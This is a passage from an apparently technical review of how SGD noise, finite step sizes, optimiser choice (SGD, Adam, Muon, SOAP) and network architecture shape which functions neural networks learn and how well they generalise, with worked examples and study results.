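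One of their results does support a role for noise. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet in batches larger than 16,384 reached the target error only with label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no apparent effect at small ones. Small batches were apparently regularising this network, and label smoothing could replace them, though adding Gaussian noise to the gradient could not.

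These replies did not settle what happens without any sampling. A batch of 4,096 is only 8% of CIFAR-10, so its gradient is still noisy. Some later attempts to match SGD with full batches failed even after long tuning.

### What finite steps add to the loss

Full-batch training would have to replace what SGD does that gradient flow does not, and part of that has nothing to do with noise. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this part with backward error analysis, a method from the numerical solution of differential equations.

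Over a time η, gradient flow moves the weights from θ to

θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + …,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The term with H appears because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent uses the starting gradient throughout and ends at θ − η∇L, so it misses the flow by (η²/2) H∇L.

Backward error analysis looks for another flow that does pass through the endpoint of the step. Give the flow an extra velocity of −ηg. Over time η this moves the weights by a further −η²g, which cancels the unwanted term if g = ½H∇L. Because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, we can also write g as ¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is then ordinary gradient flow on a modified loss,

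L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Gradient descent with finite steps therefore behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, which grows with the learning rate. At every perfect fit the gradient is zero, so the penalty is also zero and doesn't favour one perfect fit over another. But it changes the path training takes, and can therefore change which perfect fit training reaches.

Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with the model y = abx, now with real-valued weights. For the training example x = 1, y = 1, every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, and the penalty equals (η/2)(a² + b²)L, so it favours paths through smaller weights. Starting from a = 3, b = 0, infinitely small steps lead to about (3.02, 0.33), while steps with η = 0.2 lead to about (2.87, 0.35). The larger steps lead to smaller weights, but both solutions compute the same function, y = x.

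Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD that uses each of m batches once per epoch. Let L_k be the loss on batch k and H_k its matrix of second derivatives. Each step changes the gradients of all the batches that come later, which adds a term η²H_j∇L_k for every batch j that follows a batch k. Averaged over all orderings, every pair of different batches contributes half of this. Gradient flow on the full loss, run for the same total time, has the same terms, plus half a term for each batch paired with itself. SGD lacks these because it computes a batch's gradient before taking the step on that batch. The missing terms have the same form as the one for gradient descent, so the average run follows gradient flow on

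L + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖² = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

The last sum is the part of the penalty that mini-batches add. Suppose two batches have gradients of 3 and −3 with respect to a single weight. The full gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no penalty, but SGD has a penalty of 9η/4. The added penalty therefore steers SGD towards regions where the batch gradients are similar. When batches are small, this part of the penalty is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

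This bias depends on SGD taking the batches one after another and does not require randomness. Smith and colleagues show that going through the batches in any fixed order and then in reverse gives the same modified loss, up to the accuracy of the calculation.

They tested the formula on a Wide-ResNet (a wide image network with skip connections) trained on CIFAR-10. SGD gave its best test accuracy at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶. At a learning rate of only 2⁻⁹, adding the penalty explicitly raised test accuracy, and the best coefficient was also 2⁻⁶, as the formula suggests. In another experiment, they took 16 small steps on each batch instead of one large step. To first order, this leaves the noise unchanged but divides the penalty by 16. At the best learning rate for each method, test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, despite 16 times as many updates. This is good evidence that the amount of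 noise alone does not explain the benefit. The penalty may not explain all of it either, because repeated steps also limited how large the learning rate could be before training became unstable.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It describes the average of many runs and omits the oscillations that occur at very high learning rates. The result also doesn't carry over to every optimiser. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the corresponding term in Adam typically hinders reducing the gradient's L1 norm.

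### Full-batch training that matches SGD

*Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* tests whether a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, can generalise when every update uses all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The SGD baseline used batches of 128 for 300 epochs, or 117,000 updates, and reached 95.70% validation accuracy. Full-batch training with the same settings made only 300 updates and reached 75.42%.

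Geiping and colleagues closed this gap in stages. They first trained for 3,000 updates and raised the learning rate gradually at the start. The loss in full-batch training still spiked at useful learning rates, so they added gradient clipping, which scaled any gradient with a norm above 0.25 down to that norm without changing its direction. Clipping limits how far one update can move the weights, so it acts like a lower learning rate where the loss is steep. The training loss was then similar to that of SGD, but the test error was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD.

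Finally, they added the penalty from Smith and colleagues' formula, dividing the training set into fixed blocks and penalising the squared norm of each block's gradient. To find the gradient of this penalty with little computation, they moved the weights a tiny distance along the block's gradient, computed the gradient again and used the difference between the two gradients. Doubling the learning rate then improved accuracy further, which it did not do without the penalty.

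| Training of ResNet-18, with random augmentation | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| SGD with the explicit penalty | 117,000 | 95.81% |
| Full batch, settings of SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, trained longer | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a penalty on blocks of 128 and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
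| The same with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still contained some randomness, because each epoch used newly cropped and flipped versions of the images. Without augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its standard settings and 90.07% with a doubled learning rate. Geiping and colleagues then made ten augmented copies of every image in advance and kept them fixed. On this enlarged dataset, full-batch training with clipping and the penalty reached 95.11% with no randomness after initialisation, compared with 95.20% for SGD. Full-batch training that only ran for longer reached 88.44%.

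The recipe also worked for other architectures. Without further tuning, it slightly outperformed SGD for two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet. For VGG-16, an older design without skip connections, it came within about half a point of SGD after a change to the clipping threshold. Image classifiers of this kind therefore don't need sampling noise to generalise well, so noise alone cannot explain generalisation.

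The bias of SGD may still help networks generalise. The penalty that replaced mini-batches was derived from SGD and copies its effect, down to the division of the training set into blocks. Adding the penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has this bias. The results also indicate how much the bias contributes. Longer training and clipping closed about 18 of the 20 percentage points between full-batch training and SGD, and most of that difference was probably due to a failure to optimise. The penalty and the higher learning rate that it made useful added the last 1.8 points. That gain matters when choosing a training method, but the network got 93.85% of images right without the penalty, so most of its generalisation must come from something else. The architecture could be responsible, as could weight decay, initialisation and the remaining biases of gradient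 descent, which were present in every run.

Geiping and colleagues also tested the effects of batches and randomness separately. SGD with the same batches in the same order every epoch reached 95.25%, 0.45 points below the baseline. This difference seems to come from batch normalisation, since it almost vanished with a form of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch. Adding independent noise to the full-batch gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, while multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79.25%. Smith and colleagues' derivation assumes that SGD uses every example once per epoch. Drawing batches with replacement breaks that assumption but still matched the baseline at 95.70%, which does not fit neatly with the derivation.

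### Why flatness does not settle the question

Clipping and the penalty also led to visibly flatter minima. It is hard to argue from this that flatness is what matters, and that noise is just one way to get it, because networks that compute the same function have the same test error even if one sits at a much sharper minimum. In the model y = abx, for example, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute y = x. With the training example x = 1, y = 1, the largest curvature of the loss is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The same is possible in any ReLU network. Hoffer and colleagues, citing work by Dinh and colleagues, note that one can multiply all the weights into a unit by a positive number c and divide the weights out of it by c. This leaves the function unchanged but can make the minimum as sharp as one likes.

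Flatness could still be a useful sign of generalisation among the solutions that training usually finds. Geiping and colleagues cite a comparison of many measures in which those based on flatness looked most promising for predicting test error. But Keskar and colleagues' own experiments suggest that flatness and generalisation are only loosely linked. When they tried to improve large-batch training with data augmentation and adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the network), both methods reduced the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

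Even if flat minima generalise better, noise is not the only way to reach them. Near a minimum with curvature c, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step, so training cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore rules out the sharpest minima even without noise. A random draw of weights would also tend to land in flat regions, because they fill more of weight space. A preference for flat minima could therefore come from the parameter-function map as well as from the optimiser.

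Barrett and Dherin's penalty also differs from the escape that Keskar and colleagues described, because it guides training along shallower slopes but does not move it out of a valley. For learning rates at which Barrett and Dherin's approximation holds, the local minima of the original loss are still local minima of the modified loss.

### Where noise does change the solution

There are problems in which noise makes a large difference, and the squared-weight model of the previous section provides a small one. The model has w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and its only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5. If the error at some step is s, gradient descent multiplies u₁ by 1 − 2ηs and u₂ by 1 − 4ηs. The ratio u₁²/u₂ therefore grows by a factor of

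(1 − 2ηs)² / (1 − 4ηs) = 1 + 4η²s² / (1 − 4ηs).

For small steps this factor is slightly greater than 1, whether the error is positive or negative. In ordinary training the error goes to zero and the ratio stops growing. If we add fresh random noise to the target at every step, the error never stays at zero and the ratio keeps growing. Fitting the target keeps w₁ + 2w₂ close to 5, so u₂ has to shrink towards zero, and the weights drift to (5, 0). The prediction for the input (1, 0) is then 5, whereas noiseless training from a small start gave 0.016. In the plain linear model, the same noise only pushes the weights back and forth along the direction (1, 2), so it doesn't change which solution training finds.

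*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) analysed this effect for networks of any width and depth. Near weights that fit the training data perfectly, SGD with label noise acts as if the loss had an extra penalty. For each training example, the penalty is the squared norm of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. In the example above, the penalty is 4(w₁ + 4w₂), which is smallest at (5, 0) among the non-negative weights that fit. If all inputs have the same average square, the penalty is proportional to the L1 norm of w, so the noise favours sparse solutions.

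Ordinary mini-batches do not alter the labels, and their noise fades once the network fits every example. Any effect of this noise on the final function must therefore come from the path training takes to reach that fit. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks: a Provable Benefit of Stochasticity* (2021) studies this case for the same family of models.

*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) gives a sharper separation between SGD and gradient descent for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one. SGD needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the lowest possible expected loss on new data. The paper constructs problems on which gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, that means roughly ten thousand steps for SGD and a hundred million for gradient descent, ignoring constants.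 If gradient descent stops after as many steps as SGD needs, it may overfit badly, and adding a regulariser to the training loss makes essentially no difference.

Convex problems have no poor local minima, so SGD's advantage here cannot come from escaping them. The theorem rules out the claim that adding the right penalty to the loss always lets gradient descent match SGD, at least for the kinds of penalty that Amir and colleagues consider. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that gradient descent does worse on photographs. It also doesn't conflict with Geiping and colleagues, who show only that full-batch training can match SGD on some problems.

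### Training that uses each example once

The debate so far has been about networks that go through the same data many times and can fit it perfectly. Noise plays a different role when training ends before the network has seen all of its data once, as is common for language models with very large collections of text. Each batch is then new to the network, so on average its gradient equals the gradient of the expected loss on new data. SGD therefore descends the loss that measures generalisation, with sampling error added, and makes no repeated passes over a training set that the network could memorise.

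Smith and colleagues derived the extra penalty from mini-batches by comparing SGD with gradient flow on the training loss. If we repeat their calculation for fresh, independent batches and compare SGD with gradient flow on the expected loss, the terms for individual batches cancel on average. To the same order, this leaves only the (η/4)‖∇L‖² penalty of ordinary gradient descent, where L is now the expected loss. Noise can still move individual runs away from this average, and in a non-convex problem it could lead them to different solutions.

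Shallue and colleagues' experiments fit the view that noise mainly affects how efficiently language models train. They trained Transformers on two collections of text, one with about 30 million sentences and the other with about 26 billion. On both, doubling a small batch halved the number of updates needed to reach a given validation error, but further increases helped less and eventually not at all. On the smaller collection, no run came close to the lowest error the network could reach, and the largest compute budget gave the best result. For a fixed number of updates, larger and therefore less noisy batches did better.

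These models were small by current standards. All of the comparisons measure error, so they would not distinguish between two networks that predict text equally well on average but have learned different functions.

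## Does the choice of optimiser change what a network learns?

Different optimisers can produce networks that score differently on new data, or that score equally well but compute different functions. Most research has compared scores, and much of it concerns adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam, which scale each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. These methods often train quickly, and for years many researchers suspected that they generalise worse than SGD.

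### Do adaptive methods generalise worse?

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, supported this suspicion with a constructed problem and four experiments. The problem is to train a linear classifier with the squared loss on labels of +1 and −1. The first input feature equals the label, so it is enough to classify every example. The next two features are always 1. Each example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all others. Positive examples have one private feature each, and negative examples have five.

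Suppose the training set has 60 positive and 40 negative examples, and every weight starts at zero. Gradient descent and the adaptive methods then reach these two perfect fits:

| | Gradient descent | AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the label feature | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Weight of a positive example's private feature | 0.01 | 0.25 |
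| Weight of a negative example's private feature | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Score of a new positive example | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Score of a new negative example | −0.94 | 0.25 |

At the first step, all 100 examples push the weight of the label feature in the same direction. Positive and negative examples push the weight of a constant feature in opposite directions, leaving a net push of 20, and only one example pushes the weight of each private feature. Gradient descent moves the weights in these proportions, while the adaptive methods move every weight equally far, as sign descent does. A new example has private features that were absent from training, so only the first three weights affect its score. The adaptive methods give every new example a positive score and misclassify all the negative ones, while gradient descent makes no errors.

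Which optimiser does better depends on the true function, as in the earlier linear examples. Equal weights would be right if many features mattered equally. The proof also leaves out ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator.

Wilson and colleagues tuned the initial learning rate and its decay, and left the other settings at their defaults. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, reached 9.60%. But the adaptive methods also ended with higher training error, so part of this gap may come from worse optimisation. The evidence of worse generalisation was clearer for a language model that scores parse trees, where Adam had one of the best training curves but the worst result on held-out data.

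Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, argued that such rankings depend on which settings the experimenter tunes. Ignoring a correction for early steps, Adam changes a weight by

−α m / (√v + ε),

where m is the running average of its gradient and v that of its squared gradient. Take two weights with steady gradients of 0.01 and 1. With ε = 10⁻⁸, both move equally far. With ε = 100, the second moves about 99 times as far as the first, which is almost the ratio of their gradients. If α grows in proportion to ε, Adam turns into SGD with momentum as ε increases.

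SGD with momentum is a limiting case of Adam, and plain SGD is SGD with momentum where the momentum coefficient is zero. An optimiser that contains another as a special case cannot do worse if it is tuned well enough, because tuning can make it match the simpler method. This holds for any measure of success that the tuning targets. In practice the right settings could be too hard to find, so Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on image and language tasks, with 10 to 100 tuning trials per optimiser. The more general optimiser never did worse, within the error bars.

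Choi and colleagues also reran the CIFAR-10 comparison with Wilson and colleagues' code. With the original tuning, they reproduced the gap, but when they tuned momentum and ε as well, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. Schneider and colleagues had called for equal tuning budgets in their benchmark suite, *DeepOBS* (2019), but they tuned only the learning rate for their own baselines. On one of the suite's image tasks, Adam did worse than SGD with momentum under that protocol, but better once Choi and colleagues tuned all the hyperparameters.

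These results show what Adam can achieve, which is not quite the same as what it is biased towards. The best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, the best result came from NAdam, a variant of Adam, with ε = 9,475. A constant that large presumably outweighs √v, so the optimiser hardly adapts at all. If Adam matches momentum by behaving like it, the two may still have different biases at their usual settings. On CIFAR-10, though, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to equalise the test errors in Choi and colleagues' own training setup, without any change to ε.

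### Speed and generalisation in language models

Tuning did not remove differences in speed between optimisers. On a Transformer language model, Choi and colleagues found that Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach a target error. Developers of large language models mostly use AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of through the gradient.

AdamW's main current rivals, including Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon evens out the size of its update across directions. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that SOAP rescales its update as AdamW does, but along directions computed from the gradients. When those directions are the coordinate axes, SOAP is exactly AdamW. Neither AdamW nor Muon is a special case of the other, so we cannot use the argument from inclusion to rank them.

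Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For models up to 520 million weights, they tuned each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change helped. Improving the learning rate alone made a widely used AdamW baseline about twice as fast. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, meaning that AdamW would need at most 1.4 times as much data to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. At that size, Muon averaged 66.98 on ten language benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15.

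Others report larger gains. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon is roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW at training models with several billion weights, and notes that the Kimi K2 models used it. Wen and colleagues attribute many claims of this size to weak baselines, and their own extrapolation predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. But they also extrapolated the optimiser settings for their largest models, and checked them with a full sweep only for AdamW. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points to work in which an optimiser's gains vanish when its settings are scaled incorrectly, so an error in Muon's settings could have hidden some of its advantage.

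*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), a newer comparison, reports a validation loss for Muon that is 0.057 lower than AdamW's at 124 million weights and 0.041 lower at 760 million. SOAP did slightly better than Muon at both sizes, but each step took twice as long at the larger one. The paper proposes a rival optimiser, so its baseline results warrant some caution.

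These comparisons mainly measure how soon an optimiser reaches a given loss. If Muon reaches AdamW's final loss with 30% less data, it may have found the same kind of solution earlier. An implicit bias towards better generalisation would show up as a lower loss on new data at equal training loss. Wen and colleagues also found that training and evaluation losses followed roughly the same relationship for every optimiser. They contrast this with architectures, which can generalise very differently according to work they cite.

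This supports the view that the choice among gradient optimisers matters little, but the test was not demanding. The training collection held about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the longest run at 1.2 billion weights used 193 billion, so the models did not need to see any text twice. In such single-pass training, the training and evaluation losses can hardly diverge. The evaluation text came from a different collection, however, which makes the agreement somewhat more informative.

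### Networks that tie on error

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) compared networks' predictions as well as their errors. They trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility of US stocks from the previous 100 days, using four architectures and three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon). They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each of the twelve combinations and ran each one 13 times. Of the 66 comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in test error.

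Cortesi and colleagues found that, for fully connected networks, changing the optimiser changed the predictions more than rerunning training with the same one. They measured the distance between two networks as the root mean square difference of their outputs on 564,795 held-out observations. Two Adam runs were 0.040 apart on average and two Muon runs 0.012 apart, while an Adam run and a Muon run were 0.054 apart. The effect was smaller for Transformers, and it was not clear for SGD against Adam in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

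They then gave the optimisers the same starting weights and the same order of batches. In eleven of twelve comparisons, networks trained with different optimisers ended up 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs with a single optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon in the Transformer. So in most of these networks, P_OPT depends on the optimiser even though the average error hardly does.

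The networks also drew on different parts of the input. LSTMs trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave considerable weight to a band of days further back. Portfolios built by ranking stocks on the forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns, but the amount of trading they required differed by up to 58%.

The paired networks' predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error. If two forecasts have equal mean squared error and are a distance D apart, averaging them lowers that error by D²/4. Even at 17%, averaging would reduce the squared error by only about 0.7%, so the disagreement is real but small compared with the noise in the task. Ordinary linear regression also did about as well as the networks, with an error of 0.5751 against 0.5752 for the fully connected network trained with Adam. Many different functions can have about the same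 error on a task like this, which may be less true of image recognition.

Two language models can perform equally well on their training task even though one has learned less useful internal features. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using artificial text from a random grammar, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained Transformers to fill in masked words, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to recover parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

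| Network | Loss on masked words | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained with an added objective meant to spoil the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts masked words with the lowest possible loss, yet it has the worst features. A large enough Transformer could implement it, so ordinary training must favour a different solution. Liu and colleagues also found that features kept improving after the loss had stopped falling.

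Liu and colleagues explain this by gradient noise, which persists at the minimum of the loss. Even the best possible predictor can't be certain of a masked word, so individual examples still have non-zero gradients there, and the covariance of the noise equals H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They proved that, under certain conditions, SGD with a small learning rate η then drifts along the set of minima over roughly 1/η² steps, towards flatter minima, where the sum of H's diagonal entries is smaller. In their experiments, this sum was 8.0 for the network trained with AdamW and 19.3 for the spoiled one.

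The theorem covers plain SGD, but the ordinary Transformers all used AdamW, so the experiments don't compare one standard optimiser with another. They do show that the training procedure can affect the features a network learns even when the loss is the same. The spoiled network shows only that worse solutions exist, since no one would use its training objective in practice.

### What later training brings out

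*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard optimisers by fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on a narrower dataset. Fine-tuning improves a model on that data but usually makes it worse at what it learned before. The study measured both effects across nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, with models of 30 to 600 million weights.

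Muon gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every amount of data. With little pretraining data, the Muon models also learned more and forgot less in fine-tuning, but beyond a certain amount the AdamW models did better. On a dataset of mathematical questions, this change came at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. Fine-tuning the Muon models with AdamW instead of Muon did not consistently help, so a mismatch between the two stages is unlikely to explain the result.

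Li, Gai and colleagues attribute the reversal to how robust a model's predictions are. For each prediction, they subtract the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the right one, then divide by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the right token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, this margin-to-spread ratio is 3. A higher ratio makes random changes to the scores less likely to put a wrong token on top. Models trained with Muon had the higher ratio when pretraining data were scarce, and those trained with AdamW had it when data were plentiful.

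They proved a similar result for a single matrix that stores random facts. After one training step from a zero matrix, the ratio for gradient descent divided by the ratio for Muon rises towards 3π/8 ≈ 1.18 as the number of facts per dimension grows. The proof covers gradient descent rather than AdamW. Simulations of longer training showed the same trend.

These results show that a network with a lower loss can be worse to build on. They are less clear about implicit bias, because the models were matched on the amount of data, not on loss. Muon's models were further along in training, which alone might have made them easier to disrupt. Comparing AdamW and Muon checkpoints at equal pretraining loss would help separate this effect from implicit bias.

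In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues also looked at forgetting, in much smaller networks. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, a forerunner of SOAP that also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. All three optimisers started from the same weights, and each had its settings tuned separately. The network trained with Shampoo forgot the least, and its internal features varied along fewer directions.

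In a second experiment, networks learned the digits two at a time. After the last pair, the network trained with Adam was accurate only on that pair, while the one trained with Shampoo still recognised some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD and Adam update each weight as if it acted alone, which causes unnecessary changes that later steps have to correct. These changes would spread what the network has learned over more of its capacity, making it easier to lose when the task changes.

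Each network used the same optimiser for every task, so Shampoo may have found a solution to the first task that is more robust to further training, or it may disrupt that solution less while learning the second. Training some networks with Shampoo on the first task and Adam on the second, and others in the reverse order, would separate these possibilities.

### Which functions can training reach?

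Pascanu and colleagues use these experiments to support a broader argument that training may never reach many of the functions a network can represent. They give the example of recurrent networks, which can in principle carry out any computation with suitable weights. To find those weights, however, gradient descent may have to cross regions where the gradient almost vanishes. The set of functions that training can reach then depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture, and a theorem about what an architecture can represent may be a poor guide to what it will learn.

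They also argue that researchers could design optimisers to produce particular properties, even if training becomes slower. An existing method called Power-propagation makes networks sparse by replacing each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is greater than 1, and training φ. With infinitely small steps of gradient descent, θ then follows

dθ/dt = −α² |θ|^(2−2/α) ∂L/∂θ.

Weights near zero hardly move, so training relies on the weights that are already large. With α = 2 and positive weights, this is the squared-weight model from the exactly solvable cases. Pascanu and colleagues propose leaving the network as it is and multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of |θ|. They argue that this is equivalent to changing the network, but they do not test the new optimiser.

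They first raise the counterargument that changing the parameterisation may be able to do whatever changing the optimiser can, as with squared weights and mirror descent. They do not dispute this, and recommend exploring both. Changing the optimiser is more practical when fine-tuning a network that someone else has trained, because the architecture is already fixed but the optimiser can still be chosen.

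The architecture and the optimiser can work against each other. For example, power-propagation loses much of its effect under ordinary Adam, which rescales the small gradients that would otherwise keep weights near zero.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

Networks trained with different optimisers can reach the same accuracy on a test set and still have learned different things. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images can disagree on up to 10% of them, and they may disagree more on images unlike those in the test set. If the optimisers' settings were poorly chosen, a difference between the networks is not proof that the choice of optimiser matters, because better tuning might remove it.

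A fair test would use the same architecture, data, starting weights and order of batches for every optimiser, and repeat each run from several starting points to measure how much results vary when the optimiser stays the same. It would also tune each optimiser separately and with equal effort, because the best settings can differ between optimisers. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, and about 0.1 for AdamW. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, so even the same weight decay would have different effects at different learning rates.

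The test would also compare networks at equal training loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, made this comparison for a family of optimisers that divide each step by (v + ε)^p, where p = 0 is close to momentum and p = 1/2 is close to Adam. Once they matched the training loss, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared, but changing p still altered how updates were shared among the weights. That effect is partly built in, since p directly sets how updates are shared. Their results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, are more informative about the learned function. A larger p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, and it changed which images were hard.

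An experimenter should tune everything, including ε, to find out whether Adam can generalise as well as SGD. But this tuning may choose settings at which the two optimisers behave alike, because a large ε suppresses Adam's usual rescaling. Testing whether that rescaling has a bias of its own therefore requires keeping ε small enough to preserve it.

Finally, the test would compare outputs on individual inputs, including unusual ones, and train all the networks further in the same way. Of the studies that compare standard optimisers, Cortesi and colleagues' comes closest to this test. They matched starting weights and batches, tuned each optimiser separately and repeated the runs. But they matched test error only approximately, and they used a task on which a linear model does as well as a network. We can't yet tell from their results how much SGD, Adam and Muon would differ on photographs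 or text under the same controls.

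## Which functions does the architecture favour before training?

A network with random weights computes some function even before training. If some functions appear far more often than others among such networks, the architecture and its random weights favour those functions before any training. The prior P(f), the probability that a randomly drawn network computes f, measures this preference. Drawing the weights many times and counting how often each function appears gives a direct estimate of P(f), but this only works on problems small enough for the same function to appear repeatedly.

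### Counting functions of seven bits

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis counted the functions of a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output. The inputs and output are each 0 or 1, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network can compute almost all of them. If they were all equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not give the same function twice.

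Some functions came up repeatedly. In samples of up to ten billion draws, the r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the millionth most common about one in 89 million. Gaussian and uniform weights gave nearly the same curve of probability against rank. If the formula held for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can produce at most ten billion different functions.

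To find out which functions are common, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis wrote each one as a string of 128 labels and measured how well the string compresses. Their measure comes from *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) and builds on the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before. The complexity is the number of pieces, averaged over reading forwards and backwards, times 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For example, with the inputs in numerical order, the function that copies the last input gives the string 0101…. It has three pieces (0, then 1, then a long repeat of what came before), so its complexity is 21. A string without a pattern breaks into many more pieces. All the functions with high probability had low complexity.

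Direct counting is impractical for images, but the probabilities can be estimated for very wide networks. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution that can be calculated from the architecture, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). On ten images of handwritten digits, its estimates agreed closely with direct counts from a network of finite width. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis then used the NNGP to estimate the probabilities of the labels that random convolutional networks gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as measured by how densely the decision boundaries lie among the images.

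They also estimated the prior probability of the labels in training sets of 10,000 images. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. A network that can fit both true and random labels may therefore be far more likely to produce the true ones before training.

### Why probable functions must be simple

These measurements agree with an upper bound that Dingle and colleagues derived for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs. Applied to the parameter-function map, where the weights are the inputs and the functions are the outputs, it is

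P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's labels. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The constant a is positive and determines how steeply the upper limit falls as functions become more complex, while b shifts the limit up or down for all functions alike.

The argument assumes that a short program can describe the map from weights to functions. Another short program can then run through all settings of the weights, at some finite precision, and record how often each function appears. It can assign each function a code word, with shorter words for more frequent functions, much as Morse code gives the most common letters the shortest signals. The code word for f needs about 1 − log₂P(f) bits, so a function with probability 1/1,024 needs about 11 bits. The program and the code word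 together specify f, so K(f) cannot be much larger than the length of the code word. Complex functions therefore need long code words, which means they must be improbable.

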